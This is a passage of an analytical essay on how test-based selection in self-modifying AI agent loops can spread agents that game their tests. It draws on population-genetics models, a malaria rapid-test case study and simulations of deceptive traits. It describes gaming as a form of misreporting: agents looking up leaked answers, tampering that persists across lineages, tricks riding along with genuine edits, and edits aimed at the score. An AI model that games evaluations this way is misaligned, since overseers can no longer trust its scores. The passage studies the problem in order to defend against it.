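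Whether gamers go on to take over depends on the genuine variants, whose pass rates can also differ. If a tenth of the genuine variants in the illustration pass 97% of the time, and their descendants do the same, the gamer share peaks at about 3% near round 40 and falls to 1.4% by round 100, instead of reaching 71%. In the long run, average pass rates matter less than whether the best gamers pass more often than the best genuine variants. Overly strict tests are therefore more harmful than they first appear, because they limit how often any genuine variant can pass but don't limit a variant that copies the original fix.

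### Malaria parasites that escape a rapid test

Malaria control provides a real-world example of a test that has come to catch a smaller share of what it is meant to detect. Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite behind most malaria deaths, detect a protein called HRP2 in a drop of the patient's blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, hrp2, and these usually pass the test, meaning that a patient who carries only such parasites tests negative. Clinics used to treat many fevers as malaria without a test, but in 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended testing first. Health workers who follow that rule give drugs to patients with detectable parasites, while parasites without hrp2 remain in the blood, where mosquitoes can pick them up.

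To find out how strongly this favours the deletion, Watson, Slater and colleagues (2017) simulated people day by day as they caught, carried and cleared infections in *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*. People who fall ill in the model seek treatment with a fixed probability. Those who carry only parasites with the deletion mostly go untreated. But if even one strain in a person's blood still makes HRP2, the test is positive and the drugs clear every strain. Parasites with the deletion therefore gain most when they are the only parasites in a host, which is more common where malaria is rare.

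Selection in the model was therefore strongest where few people have malaria and many of the sick seek treatment. In simulations that started with the deletion in 8% of parasites, its average frequency after 20 years was 64%. It was 56% if a related protein, HRP3, triggered the test in a quarter of the infections that would otherwise escape detection. The deletion spread more slowly when health workers ignored negative results or also used a microscope. It quickly died out when it reduced a parasite's transmission to less than 90% of normal, which is the case of w below 1.

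Watson and colleagues fitted the model to a survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo and estimated that 6% of parasites there lacked hrp2 before the tests arrived. That estimate now looks doubtful. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study of patients with symptoms in the same regions, using better laboratory methods, found no infections with the deletion. The 2025 version of the model uses data from Eritrea and Ethiopia instead. It estimates that parasites with the deletion transmit at 96.4% of the normal rate and have a 25% chance of triggering the test anyway, with a range of 14% to 41%.

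The best evidence that selection happened comes from Ethiopia. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) examined blood samples from before the tests were in wide use and found that 2 of 74 infections lacked both hrp2 and the gene for HRP3, so the trait was present at a low level before it became useful. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities in 2017 and 2018. It estimated that tests for HRP2 would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the deletion, ranging from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

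The two studies sampled different parts of the country, so the difference between their results isn't a growth rate. The parasites' DNA is better evidence of how the deletions spread. When a mutation spreads fast, recombination has little time to break up the DNA next to it, so its carriers share long identical stretches. Feleke and colleagues found such a stretch, over 143,000 DNA letters long, beside the hrp2 deletion and concluded that the deletion had recently expanded from a single origin. They found nothing similar beside the hrp3 deletions, which seem to be older and to have arisen several times.

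The WHO advises countries to change tests once deletions cause the tests to miss more than 5% of cases. The odds rule suggests why a threshold well below half makes sense. In the 2025 model, a region counts as high-risk if missed cases would rise from 1% to 5% within six years. As an illustration, if the odds kept growing at that pace, the tests would miss half of all cases about eleven years after reaching 5%.

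Eritrea's health ministry had used HRP2 tests since 2006 but didn't begin to receive reports of false negatives until 2014. Officials first suspected the tests, but kits brought back from the field all passed when a laboratory checked them against reference samples, because they still worked on the parasites they were designed to detect. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 26 infected patients tested at one hospital in 2016, and 10 of 24 at another, carried parasites without the hrp2 gene. The HRP2 test missed all 31 of these infections and detected the other 19. Both hospitals were in a region already known for false negatives, so the figures don't describe the whole country.

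Eritrea withdrew the tests in 2016. Three years later, Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, found the deletion in 9.4% of 715 infections. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 62%, because the two original hospitals had too few patients to contribute any samples. The deletion's 3.6% disadvantage is also too small to explain a fall of that size. Even with a new cycle of transmission every month, it would lower a share of 62% only to about 30% in three years. In Gash Barka, a zone with an earlier survey, the share fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4%. That decline is more believable, though Mihreteab and colleagues caution that differences in sampling and laboratory methods may also have lowered their figures.

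The deletion does not always spread where the test is widely used. *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* (Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 1 of 224 Kenyan samples collected up to five years after the national rollout, although the 2025 model rates most of Kenya as high-risk. None of the 93 samples from before the rollout had it, and selection can't spread a trait that is absent. Several sampling sites were also in areas of high transmission, where the model predicts weak selection. The test still missed 21 infections in Kenya, but 20 of these had both genes intact and the other lacked only hrp3. Most of these misses were probably the malaria equivalent of lucky passes, caused by low parasite numbers or similar accidents that the parasites' offspring would not inherit.

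In Peru, by contrast, parasites with the deletion became common in places that had never relied on HRP2 tests, and nobody yet knows why. So the spread of a trait that defeats a test is not enough to show that the test selected it. The case for selection by testing is stronger in Ethiopia because the timing, the DNA and a known mechanism all support it.

The parallel between malaria and self-modifying agents is limited mainly because no parasite tests negative by being harmless. The competition is between parasites that the test catches and parasites that it misses, so the case is evidence about how the catch rate falls, but not about whether agents that game a test outcompete agents that pass it honestly. Selection can also act faster on agents, because a filter can test every agent in every generation, whereas a parasite is tested only when its host falls ill and seeks care, and many infections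 never cause symptoms. A change that took a decade or more in the Horn of Africa could take a few dozen rounds in an agent population.

Without the HRP2 test, a parasite with the deletion loses its advantage but still transmits 96.4% as well as a normal one, so the deletion can persist for years. By contrast, a gamer whose trick stops working lacks the skill being tested, so it passes only as often as any other variant without that skill. With the pass rates from the batch of 1,000, each later round would cut the number of such variants per genuine variant by about 94%.

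## How modification creates new gamers, and when they take over

The odds rule assumed that every child has the same type as its parent. In real rewriting, genuine variants also produce some gaming children, so new gamers appear in every generation, no matter how many the test has already removed.

### Filter, then modify

Leave plain failures aside for now, and let x be the gamer share just before the filter. The filter keeps a fraction a of the genuine variants and a fraction b of the gamers, so the two types survive in the proportions 1 − x and xw. Survivors of both types then have the same average number of children. Modification turns a fraction u of the genuine survivors' children into gamers and a fraction v of the gamers' children into genuine variants. Just before the next filter, the gamer share is

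x′ = [xw(1 − v) + (1 − x)u] / (1 − x + xw)

The first term on top counts the gamers' children that are still gamers, and the second counts the new gamers.

As an illustration, take u = 1%, v = 0 and w = 0.9, and suppose that 5% of the variants are gamers. The filter cuts their share to 4.5%, and modification raises it to 5.5%. The share keeps growing until the filter removes gamers as fast as modification creates them. To find that point when v = 0, set x′ equal to x. The equation then factors:

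(1 − x) × [x(1 − w) − u] = 0

One solution is x = 1, a population made up entirely of gamers, which can't change because nothing reverts. The other is

x* = u / (1 − w)

This gives a share below 100% only while w is below 1 − u. At or above that value, gamers take over. With u = 1%, the threshold is w = 0.99, so gamers can take over even if they pass slightly less often than genuine variants. This happens because 1% of genuine variants' children become gamers in every generation, while gamers' children are all gamers.

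To prevent a takeover, the test must reject more than 1 − a(1 − u) of the gamers. If a = 0.9 and u = 1%, it must reject more than 10.9% of gamers, compared with the 10% of genuine variants it rejects.

### How much depth matters

In the table, the population starts with no gamers, and again u = 1% and v = 0. All shares are measured just before the filter.

| w | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 | In the long run |
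|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 9% | 16% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 17% | 34% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 39% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 40% | 95% | 100% |

With a test as good as the one in the first row, the gamer share levels off at 1.9% by the fifth generation, because few gaming lineages last long. At w = 1, the test doesn't distinguish gamers from genuine variants, so a variant is still genuine after n generations only if no modification in its lineage produced a gamer. The gamer share is then 1 − (1 − u)^n. At w = 1.1, gamers also multiply faster than genuine variants, so their share climbs much more steeply.

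All of these figures come from one formula, which holds whenever w differs from 1 − u:

gamers per genuine variant after n generations = [u / (1 − u − w)] × [1 − (w / (1 − u))^n]

After ten generations, the rows from w = 0.9 to w = 1 have similar gamer shares, between 6% and 10%. An audit at that point would have to be very large to show whether the population was heading for 10% gamers or 100%. The takeover can also be slow. At exactly w = 0.99, gamers take 99 generations to reach half of the population and about 890 to reach 90%.

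The engineer whose agent has a lineage depth of forty therefore has more reason to worry than the odds rule implied. In that calculation, gamers started at 1% of the population and ended at 0.13% with w = 0.95 and 6.6% with w = 1.05. If the population instead starts with no gamers but u is 1%, gamers make up about 16% of the variants that pass the fortieth test with w = 0.95, and about 62% with w = 1.05. Over a long run, the supply of new gamers affects their final share far more than whether there were a few at the start.

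The overall pass rate does not show how common gamers have become. At balance, the average variant passes with probability a(1 − x* + x*w), which simplifies to a(1 − u) and so does not depend on w. With a = 0.9 and u = 1%, 89.1% of variants pass whether w is 0.5 and gamers are 2% of the population or w is 0.98 and gamers are half of it. A weaker test lets more gamers through, but each lowers the average by less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

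### Mutation–selection balance and Eigen's threshold

Population geneticists have long used the formula for x* to describe what they call mutation–selection balance, in which a harmful gene persists because mutation keeps recreating it while selection removes it. In organisms with one copy of each gene, its frequency settles at the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage it causes, which here is 1 − w. In 1935 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used the idea in reverse, estimating a human mutation rate from how common haemophilia was and how few children men with the disease had. An engineer could do the same for agents, using u = x*(1 − w). A steady gamer share of 10% before the filter and a w of 0.9 would imply that 1% of modifications create a gamer. The estimate works only once the share has stopped changing, which at w = 0.9 takes about fifty generations.

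The takeover threshold also has a counterpart in biology. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that frequent mutation can make a population lose its fittest genotype, even while selection favours it. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces the argument to two genotypes, each with a replacement rate equal to its fitness times the fraction of its offspring that carry no new mutation. The fitter genotype persists only while it has the higher replacement rate. For agents with v = 0, the two rates are a(1 − u) and b, which again gives the threshold w = 1 − u.

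Biologists call the loss an "error catastrophe", but Bull and colleagues stress that it is the end of a gradual decline. With w fixed at 0.9, the formula for x* gives 10% gamers when u is 1%, 50% when u is 5% and 90% when u is 9%, so the share rises steadily as u approaches 10%. They also distinguish the error catastrophe from extinction. A population that has lost its fittest genotype can go on growing, just as a loop that gamers have taken over can go on producing agents that pass the tests. When they wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold in a living population, so the biology supports the reasoning more than any particular number.

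Their model includes a complication that matters for agents, which is that the less fit genotype can also lose offspring to mutation. Rewriting often breaks things. Nearly half of the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run failed to meet the archive's low entry bar. Suppose that modification breaks a fraction d of genuine variants' children, so that they become plain failures, and a fraction e of gamers' children. If plain failures rarely pass, gamers take over once w exceeds

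(1 − u − d) / (1 − e)

A trick can survive rewrites that would ruin a skill. For example, an instruction to open a file of answers may keep working after a rewrite that breaks a skill depending on several tools working together. If u = 1%, d = 15% and e = 5%, the threshold falls to 0.88, so gamers can win while passing noticeably less often than genuine variants. Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest", because a genotype on a low but broad plateau of fitness can displace one on a tall, narrow peak. Bull and colleagues cite demonstrations in digital organisms and simulated RNA. Other tricks break easily. One that relies on an exact file path will fail as soon as a rewrite changes how the agent finds its files. If d and e swap values, the threshold rises to about 1.11, so gamers must pass about 11% more often than genuine variants to win. Nobody seems to have measured whether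 tricks or skills break more easily under rewriting.

### When modification can undo gaming

So far we have assumed that gamers never have genuine children. The next table shows the long-run gamer share, before the filter, for three values of the reversion rate v. It keeps u at 1% and again leaves out plain failures.

| w | v = 0 | v = 1% | v = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
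| 0.99 | 100% | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 54% |

Reversion has little effect when the test already removes most gaming lineages, because few gamers last long enough to revert. It matters much more near the threshold. At w = 1, where the test is neutral, the share of gamers settles at u / (u + v) instead of rising to 100%.

Strictly speaking, any reversion removes the threshold, because gamers keep producing genuine variants, so the genuine type never disappears. Bull and colleagues prove this for their two genotypes, but add that a population with very little reversion behaves much like one with none. For agents at w = 0.99, a reversion rate of one in a thousand still leaves gamers with a long-run share of 73%.

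The rate is probably low for most gamers, because losing a trick doesn't give a variant the skill it lacks. Suppose a variant passes by looking up answers and can do little else. If a rewrite deletes the lookup, the child fails unless the rewrite also supplies the missing skill, or the harness still contains an ancestor's working code that the trick had been bypassing. Only in those cases does the child become genuine. There is some evidence that gaming persists in real lineages. In two long-running systems, Wang and colleagues found tampering from the first ten iterations still present in the final agents.

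### Edits aimed at the score

A language model that rewrites an agent usually has information about what the loop rewards, whereas most genetic mutations arise without regard to whether they will help. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of evolution. In that paper's account, AI systems design their successors in a strongly directed way, rather than through random and roughly reversible mutations, so their evolution may have no steady state. The formula for x* assumes that u, v and w stay constant, and directed editing could change all three.

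The most obvious risk is a higher u. A random change to a harness will seldom produce working code that finds leaked answers, but a model trying to raise a score might write such code on purpose. If 30% of modifications to genuine variants produced gamers, the takeover threshold would fall to w = 0.7. With a = 0.9, the test would then have to catch more than 37% of gamers to keep any genuine variants in the population. Zhao and colleagues found that most optimisations on KernelBench improved only the proxy. That doesn't measure u, but it is a reason not to assume u is small.

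Directed edits can also raise w. A model that has seen the test can write a trick to suit it, so new gamers may pass more often than existing ones. This doesn't need many rounds, and it adds to the effect of selection, which favours subtle tricks over crude ones.

Aiming at the score doesn't always lead to gaming. Srikanth and colleagues' self-improvement loop, AIDE², included a task whose hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed. The final agent included a small patch that stopped one failure from crashing the whole evaluation. It also had an instruction in every code-writing prompt to prefer approaches that would work on data the agent couldn't see. Edits like these could lower u for later generations. The loop selected on hidden scores, which may explain why such edits survived, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites reduced gaming on their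 kernel tasks. The patch is also hard to classify because it fixes a real fault by changing how the agent's own work is scored.

Biology offers direct evidence that biased mutation can steer evolution. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which researchers grew 284 bacterial cultures with an antibiotic and recorded which mutations made them resistant. Among the mutations whose rates were measured, some arose thirty times as often as others. The estimated chance that a resistance mutation would spread once it had arisen varied only about twofold. The two resistance mutations found most often had middling fitness, and the fittest ones were rarer because they seldom arose.

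In another experiment they describe, one strain of bacteria recovered its ability to move through the same mutation over 95% of the time, while a second strain used many different ones. The first strain had a mutational hotspot, a stretch of DNA where that change happens unusually often. When researchers removed the hotspot without altering the protein, the first strain stopped relying on that mutation. When they built the hotspot into the second strain, that strain began to rely on the mutation. Showing the private tests to a model that proposes modifications could create something like a hotspot for gaming, because more of the candidates might be gamers even though the selection rule stayed the same.

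### The chance that one lineage contains a gaming edit

A balance between gamers and genuine variants requires a population in which the two compete. In a loop with a single incumbent, a low w delays gaming but sets no ceiling on it. What matters is whether the lineage has ever accepted a gaming edit, meaning an edit that adds a heritable way of passing the test without the skill. If each accepted edit has a chance q of being a gaming edit, the chance that a lineage contains at least one after n acceptances is

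1 − (1 − q)^n

An agent with a gaming edit may still have the intended skill, so this formula gives the chance that the lineage has picked up such an edit, not the chance that its latest agent is a gamer.

The value of q depends on both what the model proposes and what the filter accepts. This illustration starts with 1,000 proposals:

| Kind of edit | Proposals | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Share of accepted edits |
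|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 20% |
| Genuine improvement | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 57% |
| Neutral | 930 | 0.02 | 18.6 | 23% |

Gaming edits are 2% of proposals but 20% of accepted edits (q = 20%), because the filter discards nearly all the neutral edits, which make up most of the proposals. After seven acceptances, the lineage has a 79% chance of containing at least one gaming edit.

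Seven accepted rewrites is a realistic number. Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE² for eight days, during which it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Two other complete runs accepted two and four, for which the same q would give 36% and 59%. These percentages are not estimates for AIDE², because nobody has measured its q.

The formula needs the number of accepted edits and the share of those edits that are gaming. A log of the model's proposals alone doesn't provide either. Mixing proposals with acceptances gives the wrong probability of a gaming edit. Using the 2% rate among proposals with the seven accepted edits gives 13%, which is too low, while using the 20% rate among accepted edits with all 99 proposals gives nearly 100%, which is too high.

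Among accepted edits, the ratio of gaming edits to genuine improvements equals the ratio in which the model proposes them multiplied by the ratio of their chances of acceptance. In the illustration, that is 0.4 × 0.89, or about 0.36. Cano and colleagues give the same rule for a population in which new mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. A loop that tries one edit at a time fits that description fairly well. Halving the rate at which the model proposes gaming edits therefore lowers the ratio as much as halving their chance of acceptance. In simulations that Cano and colleagues cite, mutation bias has less influence when many mutations compete at once, so the model's bias in proposing edits may matter less in a large archive.

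The value of q may not stay at 20% for the whole run, because easy improvements may run out while the model keeps proposing tricks at the same rate. If genuine improvements fall from 5% of proposals to 1%, and neutral edits take their place, q rises to 36% and the chance of at least one gaming edit in seven acceptances is 96%. A long lineage can therefore be riskier than you would estimate from its depth alone, because later acceptances are more likely to be gaming edits than early ones.

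### Edits that ride along with others

Each edit in the table does only one thing. In practice, a single rewrite may change several files, and the filter accepts or rejects all the changes together, so a gaming edit can survive because it is bundled with a useful one. Suppose a few lines of code suppress error reports in a way that doesn't affect the current test but would hide failures in a later one. This change would have only a 2% chance of getting through on its own, by luck, but a 90% chance if the same rewrite included a genuine improvement.

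Biologists call this hitchhiking. A useless or harmful mutation becomes common through selection because it shares a genome with a beneficial one. Finding a mutation in an evolved lineage therefore doesn't prove that it helped, as Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) point out in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*. The same is true of finding a component in a successful agent's code. AIDE²'s final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution with one lucky high score. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They say it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance and which, if any, are leftovers from earlier steps.

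Most hitchhikers may be harmless, or nearly so. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses an earlier study of yeast that evolved without sex, so mutations were inherited together. About 80% of the hitchhiking mutations appeared neutral, about 3% were significantly harmful, and only one of the 116 tested lowered fitness by more than 1%. But the newer paper suggests that most mutations do some harm, too little for common growth tests to detect individually, though enough to add up. Similarly, an edit to an agent may look neutral on the benchmark but cause a flaw elsewhere that the selection test can't detect.

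A passenger can also become useful later. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules that reproduced asexually, with fitness depending on how closely each molecule folded into a target shape. They followed mutations that were harmful when they first appeared but ended up in at least 95% of the population. In more than half of these cases, later mutations had made the original mutation beneficial before it finished spreading. The rest spread through chance and hitchhiking.

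Something similar could happen with a harness. An instruction to look for saved solutions wastes time and slightly lowers the score if the agent can't read the folder they're in. If a later edit gives the agent wider access to files, the same instruction can help it pass by finding those solutions. A reviewer who judged each edit only by its immediate effect would see a slightly harmful change followed by a reasonable improvement.

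Harmful mutations also kept building up in these simulations while average fitness rose. On the line of descent leading to the final population, they occurred almost as often as beneficial ones. Raising the mutation rate increased both the number of harmful mutations and the average fitness, until fitness collapsed at the highest rate. Cowperthwaite and colleagues modelled molecules, not agents, but their result suggests that a rising score is not good evidence that a lineage is free of harmful changes.

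### Chance in a small archive

The balance at x* is an average for a large population. Bull and colleagues note that it describes a finite population well only if the number of individuals multiplied by the mutation rate is much greater than 1. With u = 1%, that requires many hundreds of variants. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 in a run and admitted about half of them. In an archive that small, gamers are usually absent until one lineage of them happens to spread through it.

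The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how likely that is. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives his formula in a general form. For organisms with one copy of each gene, a population of constant size N and a single new variant, it becomes

chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the new variant's advantage, which is w − 1 for a gamer among genuine variants. When s is zero, the chance is 1/N, because each of the N variants is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population.

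| w | Archive of 20 | Archive of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.05 | 11% | 9.5% |

At w = 0.95, a new gamer in an archive of 20 has about a third of the chance of taking over that it would have if the test were neutral. In an archive of 100, it has almost no chance. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a disadvantage smaller than 1/N, so an archive of 20 gets little benefit from a test that lowers w from 1 to 0.97.

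With u = 1%, an archive of 20 produces a new gamer about once every five generations. If each new gamer has a 1.6% chance of taking over, a takeover will happen after about 300 generations on average, even though the large-population formula predicts a stable gamer share of 20%. This calculation assumes that every generation replaces the one before it and that nothing reverts. A loop that stops after a few dozen generations will probably avoid a takeover.

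A small archive also makes it hard for selection to lower u. In systems where agents write their own modifications, some genuine lineages may produce gamers less often than others. A lineage with a u of 1% keeps about 1% more of its children genuine than one with a u of 2%. By Kimura's formula, an advantage of that size raises a new variant's chance of taking over an archive of 20 only from 5% to 6%. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes the same limit, which biologists call the drift barrier, in living populations, where chance can outweigh the benefit of fewer harmful mutations.

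Repeated losses of this kind can make a lineage steadily worse. Suppose only three variants in the archive carry no gaming edits, and the rest carry one or more. A few unlucky rounds could eliminate all three. If no later edit undoes a gaming edit, the cleanest variants left carry one each, and when chance eliminates those, the cleanest carry two. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, and each loss of the cleanest group is a "click". *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* notes that researchers have observed the process in organisms in several experiments. If no mutation reverses the damage, only recombination, which combines parts of two damaged genomes, can recreate a clean one.

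Whether the ratchet can operate in a self-modifying system depends on which versions the system discards. A loop that keeps only its latest version loses the clean one when it accepts its first gaming edit, unless the engineer has saved the earlier code. The Darwin Gödel Machine never deletes an agent from its archive, so a clean ancestor can still be chosen as a parent, though its chance may be small if gaming has raised its descendants' scores far above its own. The Mendel Gödel Machine's cross-lineage edits could spread a gaming trick, but they could also act like recombination and restore clean code to a lineage that has lost it.

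## Selection on scores: the Price equation, simulations and training loops

So far the filter has only passed or failed each variant. Many systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use graded scores that affect how many children a variant has. Gaming can also be a matter of degree, since one variant may look up the answers to a tenth of its tasks and another to half. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, can handle both graded scores and degrees of gaming.

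### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price published the equation in 1970. It needs three numbers for each parent. The first, z, is the trait of interest, which here is the share of tasks that the variant games. The second, k, is the number of its children. The third, m, is how much its children's average z differs from its own. With k̄ as the average number of children,

change in average z = Cov(k, z) / k̄ + E(k × m) / k̄

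Cov(k, z) is the covariance of k and z, the average of k × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when variants that game more have more children. This selection term gives the change that would occur if every child matched its parent. In the second term, E is an average over the parents. This transmission term measures how rewriting changes the trait, giving more weight to parents with more children.

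Here is an invented population of four:

| Variant | Tasks gamed | Score | Children | Tasks gamed by each child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 0 | – |
| B | 10% | 50% | 1 | 14% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 2 | 44% and 36% |

On average, the parents game 20% of tasks and have one child each. The average of k × z is (0 + 10 + 20 + 100) / 4 = 32.5%, so the selection term is 12.5 percentage points. B's child games 4 points more than B, and D's two children game 10 points less than D on average, so the transmission term is (4 + 0 − 20) / 4 = −4 points. Gaming therefore rises by 8.5 points to 28.5%, which matches the average of the four children.

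Gaming rises because the variants that do more of it have higher scores, whether or not the scoring program rewards gaming as such. If A and D swapped scores, and therefore numbers of children, the selection term would be −12.5 points.

The two-type model is a special case. If z is 1 for a gamer and 0 for a genuine variant, the average of z is the gamer share. In the earlier example (5% gamers, w = 0.9, u = 1%), the selection term is about −0.5 points and the transmission term about +1 point. The two terms cancel when the population reaches its balance.

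The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population but can't predict anything by itself. It requires knowing which agents had offspring, and the covariance may change in the next generation. It is useful for separating two causes of a rise in the share of agents that game the test. If gaming covaries with score, the test is at fault. If gaming rises while the selection term is zero or negative, the rewriting must be adding it, and a better filter would only partly help.

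### Skill, gaming and luck in a high score

To make a forecast, animal and plant breeders use a simpler equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of all candidates. The response R is how far their children exceed that same average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' lead that the children keep.

Luck lowers the heritability of a test score. Suppose variants have true success rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test of 60 tasks, luck adds a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Squaring these gives variances of 25 and about 42, so the heritability, the share of the variance in scores due to true differences, is 37%. Parents that scored 10 points above average would have children only about 4 points better than average. With 10 tasks the heritability would be 9%, and with 200 it would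 be 67%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run offers a rough comparison. Its best agent's lead over the first agent was about 69% as large on the full benchmark as on the tasks that guided the search. This compares one agent's results on two tests, not an agent's results with its children's, so it indicates the score's repeatability more than its heritability.

The repeatable part of a score can come from skill or from gaming. Suppose differences in skill still have a standard deviation of 5 points, and tricks add differences, independent of skill, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If all the differences are normally distributed, the parents' lead divides in proportion to the variances, as the table shows for parents that score 10 points above average.

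| Case | Points from skill | From gaming | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks | 3.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 tasks | 5.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 60 tasks, but variants differ less in skill (2 points) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

Children inherit the first two columns but not the third. Biologists would call the increase in gaming a correlated response, because nobody selected for it and it came along with a trait that somebody did select for. In general,

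response in gaming = S × (covariance of heritable gaming with score) / (variance of score)

A longer test of the same kind makes selection more effective without changing the ratio of skill to gaming. In the last row, variants have become similar in skill, perhaps because the search has used up the easy improvements. This case is more worrying, since tricks now account for over two thirds of the heritable gain. No trick is more common or more effective than in the first row, but selection acts on whatever differences remain, and the differences in skill have shrunk.

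The result would change if variants that game more tended to be less skilled, say because they spend half their time looking for leaked answers. Their lower skill would offset some of the points they gain by gaming. In this illustration, a correlation between skill and gaming below −0.6 would make the covariance between gaming and score negative, and gaming would fall.

### Eicher's simulations

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated correlated responses in populations of AI models. Each model is a bundle of "beliefs", a loose term for any information that affects its behavior. Each belief has a test signal (how good it looks to an evaluator) and a true value (how good its effects on the world are). A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

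Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score on that question is the average of those beliefs' signals, weighted by how strongly the question activates each belief. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(β × score), so β sets the strength of selection. At β = 1, scoring 0.1 higher makes a model about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent, and at β = 15, about 4.5 times. True value doesn't directly affect reproduction, so it can respond to selection only through its correlation with the signal, ρ.

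In the simplest version, signals and values follow a bivariate normal distribution centred on zero. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

At ρ = 0, the four combinations of positive and negative are equally common, so a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. The second term can be derived by plotting the beliefs as a cloud of points and stretching the axes until the cloud is circular. The deceptive quadrant becomes a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(ρ), and its share of the cloud is that angle divided by the full circle, 2π. The formula gives 16.7% at ρ = 0.5, 10.2% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1.

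The simulations have five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with 50 runs for each setting. Level 0 varies ρ and β separately, and level 1 varies them together. Level 2 draws beliefs from three clusters. Level 3 adds mutation, and level 4 lets the tests and evaluators change.

With ρ = 0 at level 0, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to an average of 34.7%. Selection raised the share of beliefs with a positive signal from a half to about 69%, and about half of those had a negative value because signal and value were unrelated. Good beliefs with a positive signal should have become more common by about the same amount, so the test did not favour deception. This is a graded version of what happened in the batch of 1,000, where gamers and genuine variants both became more common because the test removed plain failures. The average true value ended at −0.028, close to zero, as the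 correlated response predicts when the covariance is zero.

At ρ = 1, no deceptive beliefs remained and the average true value rose to 0.398. But the final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of ρ, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have distinguished a population with no deceptive beliefs from one in which a third of beliefs were deceptive.

Selection strength (β) mostly affected speed. Across all values of β, the final share of deceptive beliefs varied only between 19.0% and 21.4%. At levels 0 to 2, children are exact copies of their parents, so selection can only choose among the models present at the start. Once one lineage has taken over, no variation is left and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. The level 1 results weakly suggest that strong selection can be harmful when the test is poor. Below ρ = 0.6, a higher β went with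 a slightly lower true value, though Eicher found the effect too weak to see in the share of deceptive beliefs.

### Does a 10% cluster grow to 31.8%?

Level 2 draws beliefs from a benign cluster centred on a value of 0.7 and a signal of 0.7, a neutral cluster centred on 0.1 and 0.2, and a deceptive cluster centred on −0.7 and 0.7. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population, which Eicher calls "a troubling result".

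The 10% and the 31.8% aren't directly comparable, because the first includes only beliefs drawn from one cluster, while the second includes all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value. The neutral cluster lies close to zero on both scales, so many of its beliefs meet that definition from the start. A fair comparison would replace the 10% with the share of all beliefs that met the definition before selection.

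That share depends on the spread of each cluster and on how the other 90% of beliefs divide between the benign and neutral clusters. The table's figures are based on an assumed even split, a standard deviation of 0.5 on both scales and no correlation between the scales within a cluster.

| Cluster | Share of all beliefs | Deceptive beliefs within the cluster | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
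| Benign | 45% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| Neutral | 45% | 27.6% | 12.4% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 84.5% | 8.5% |

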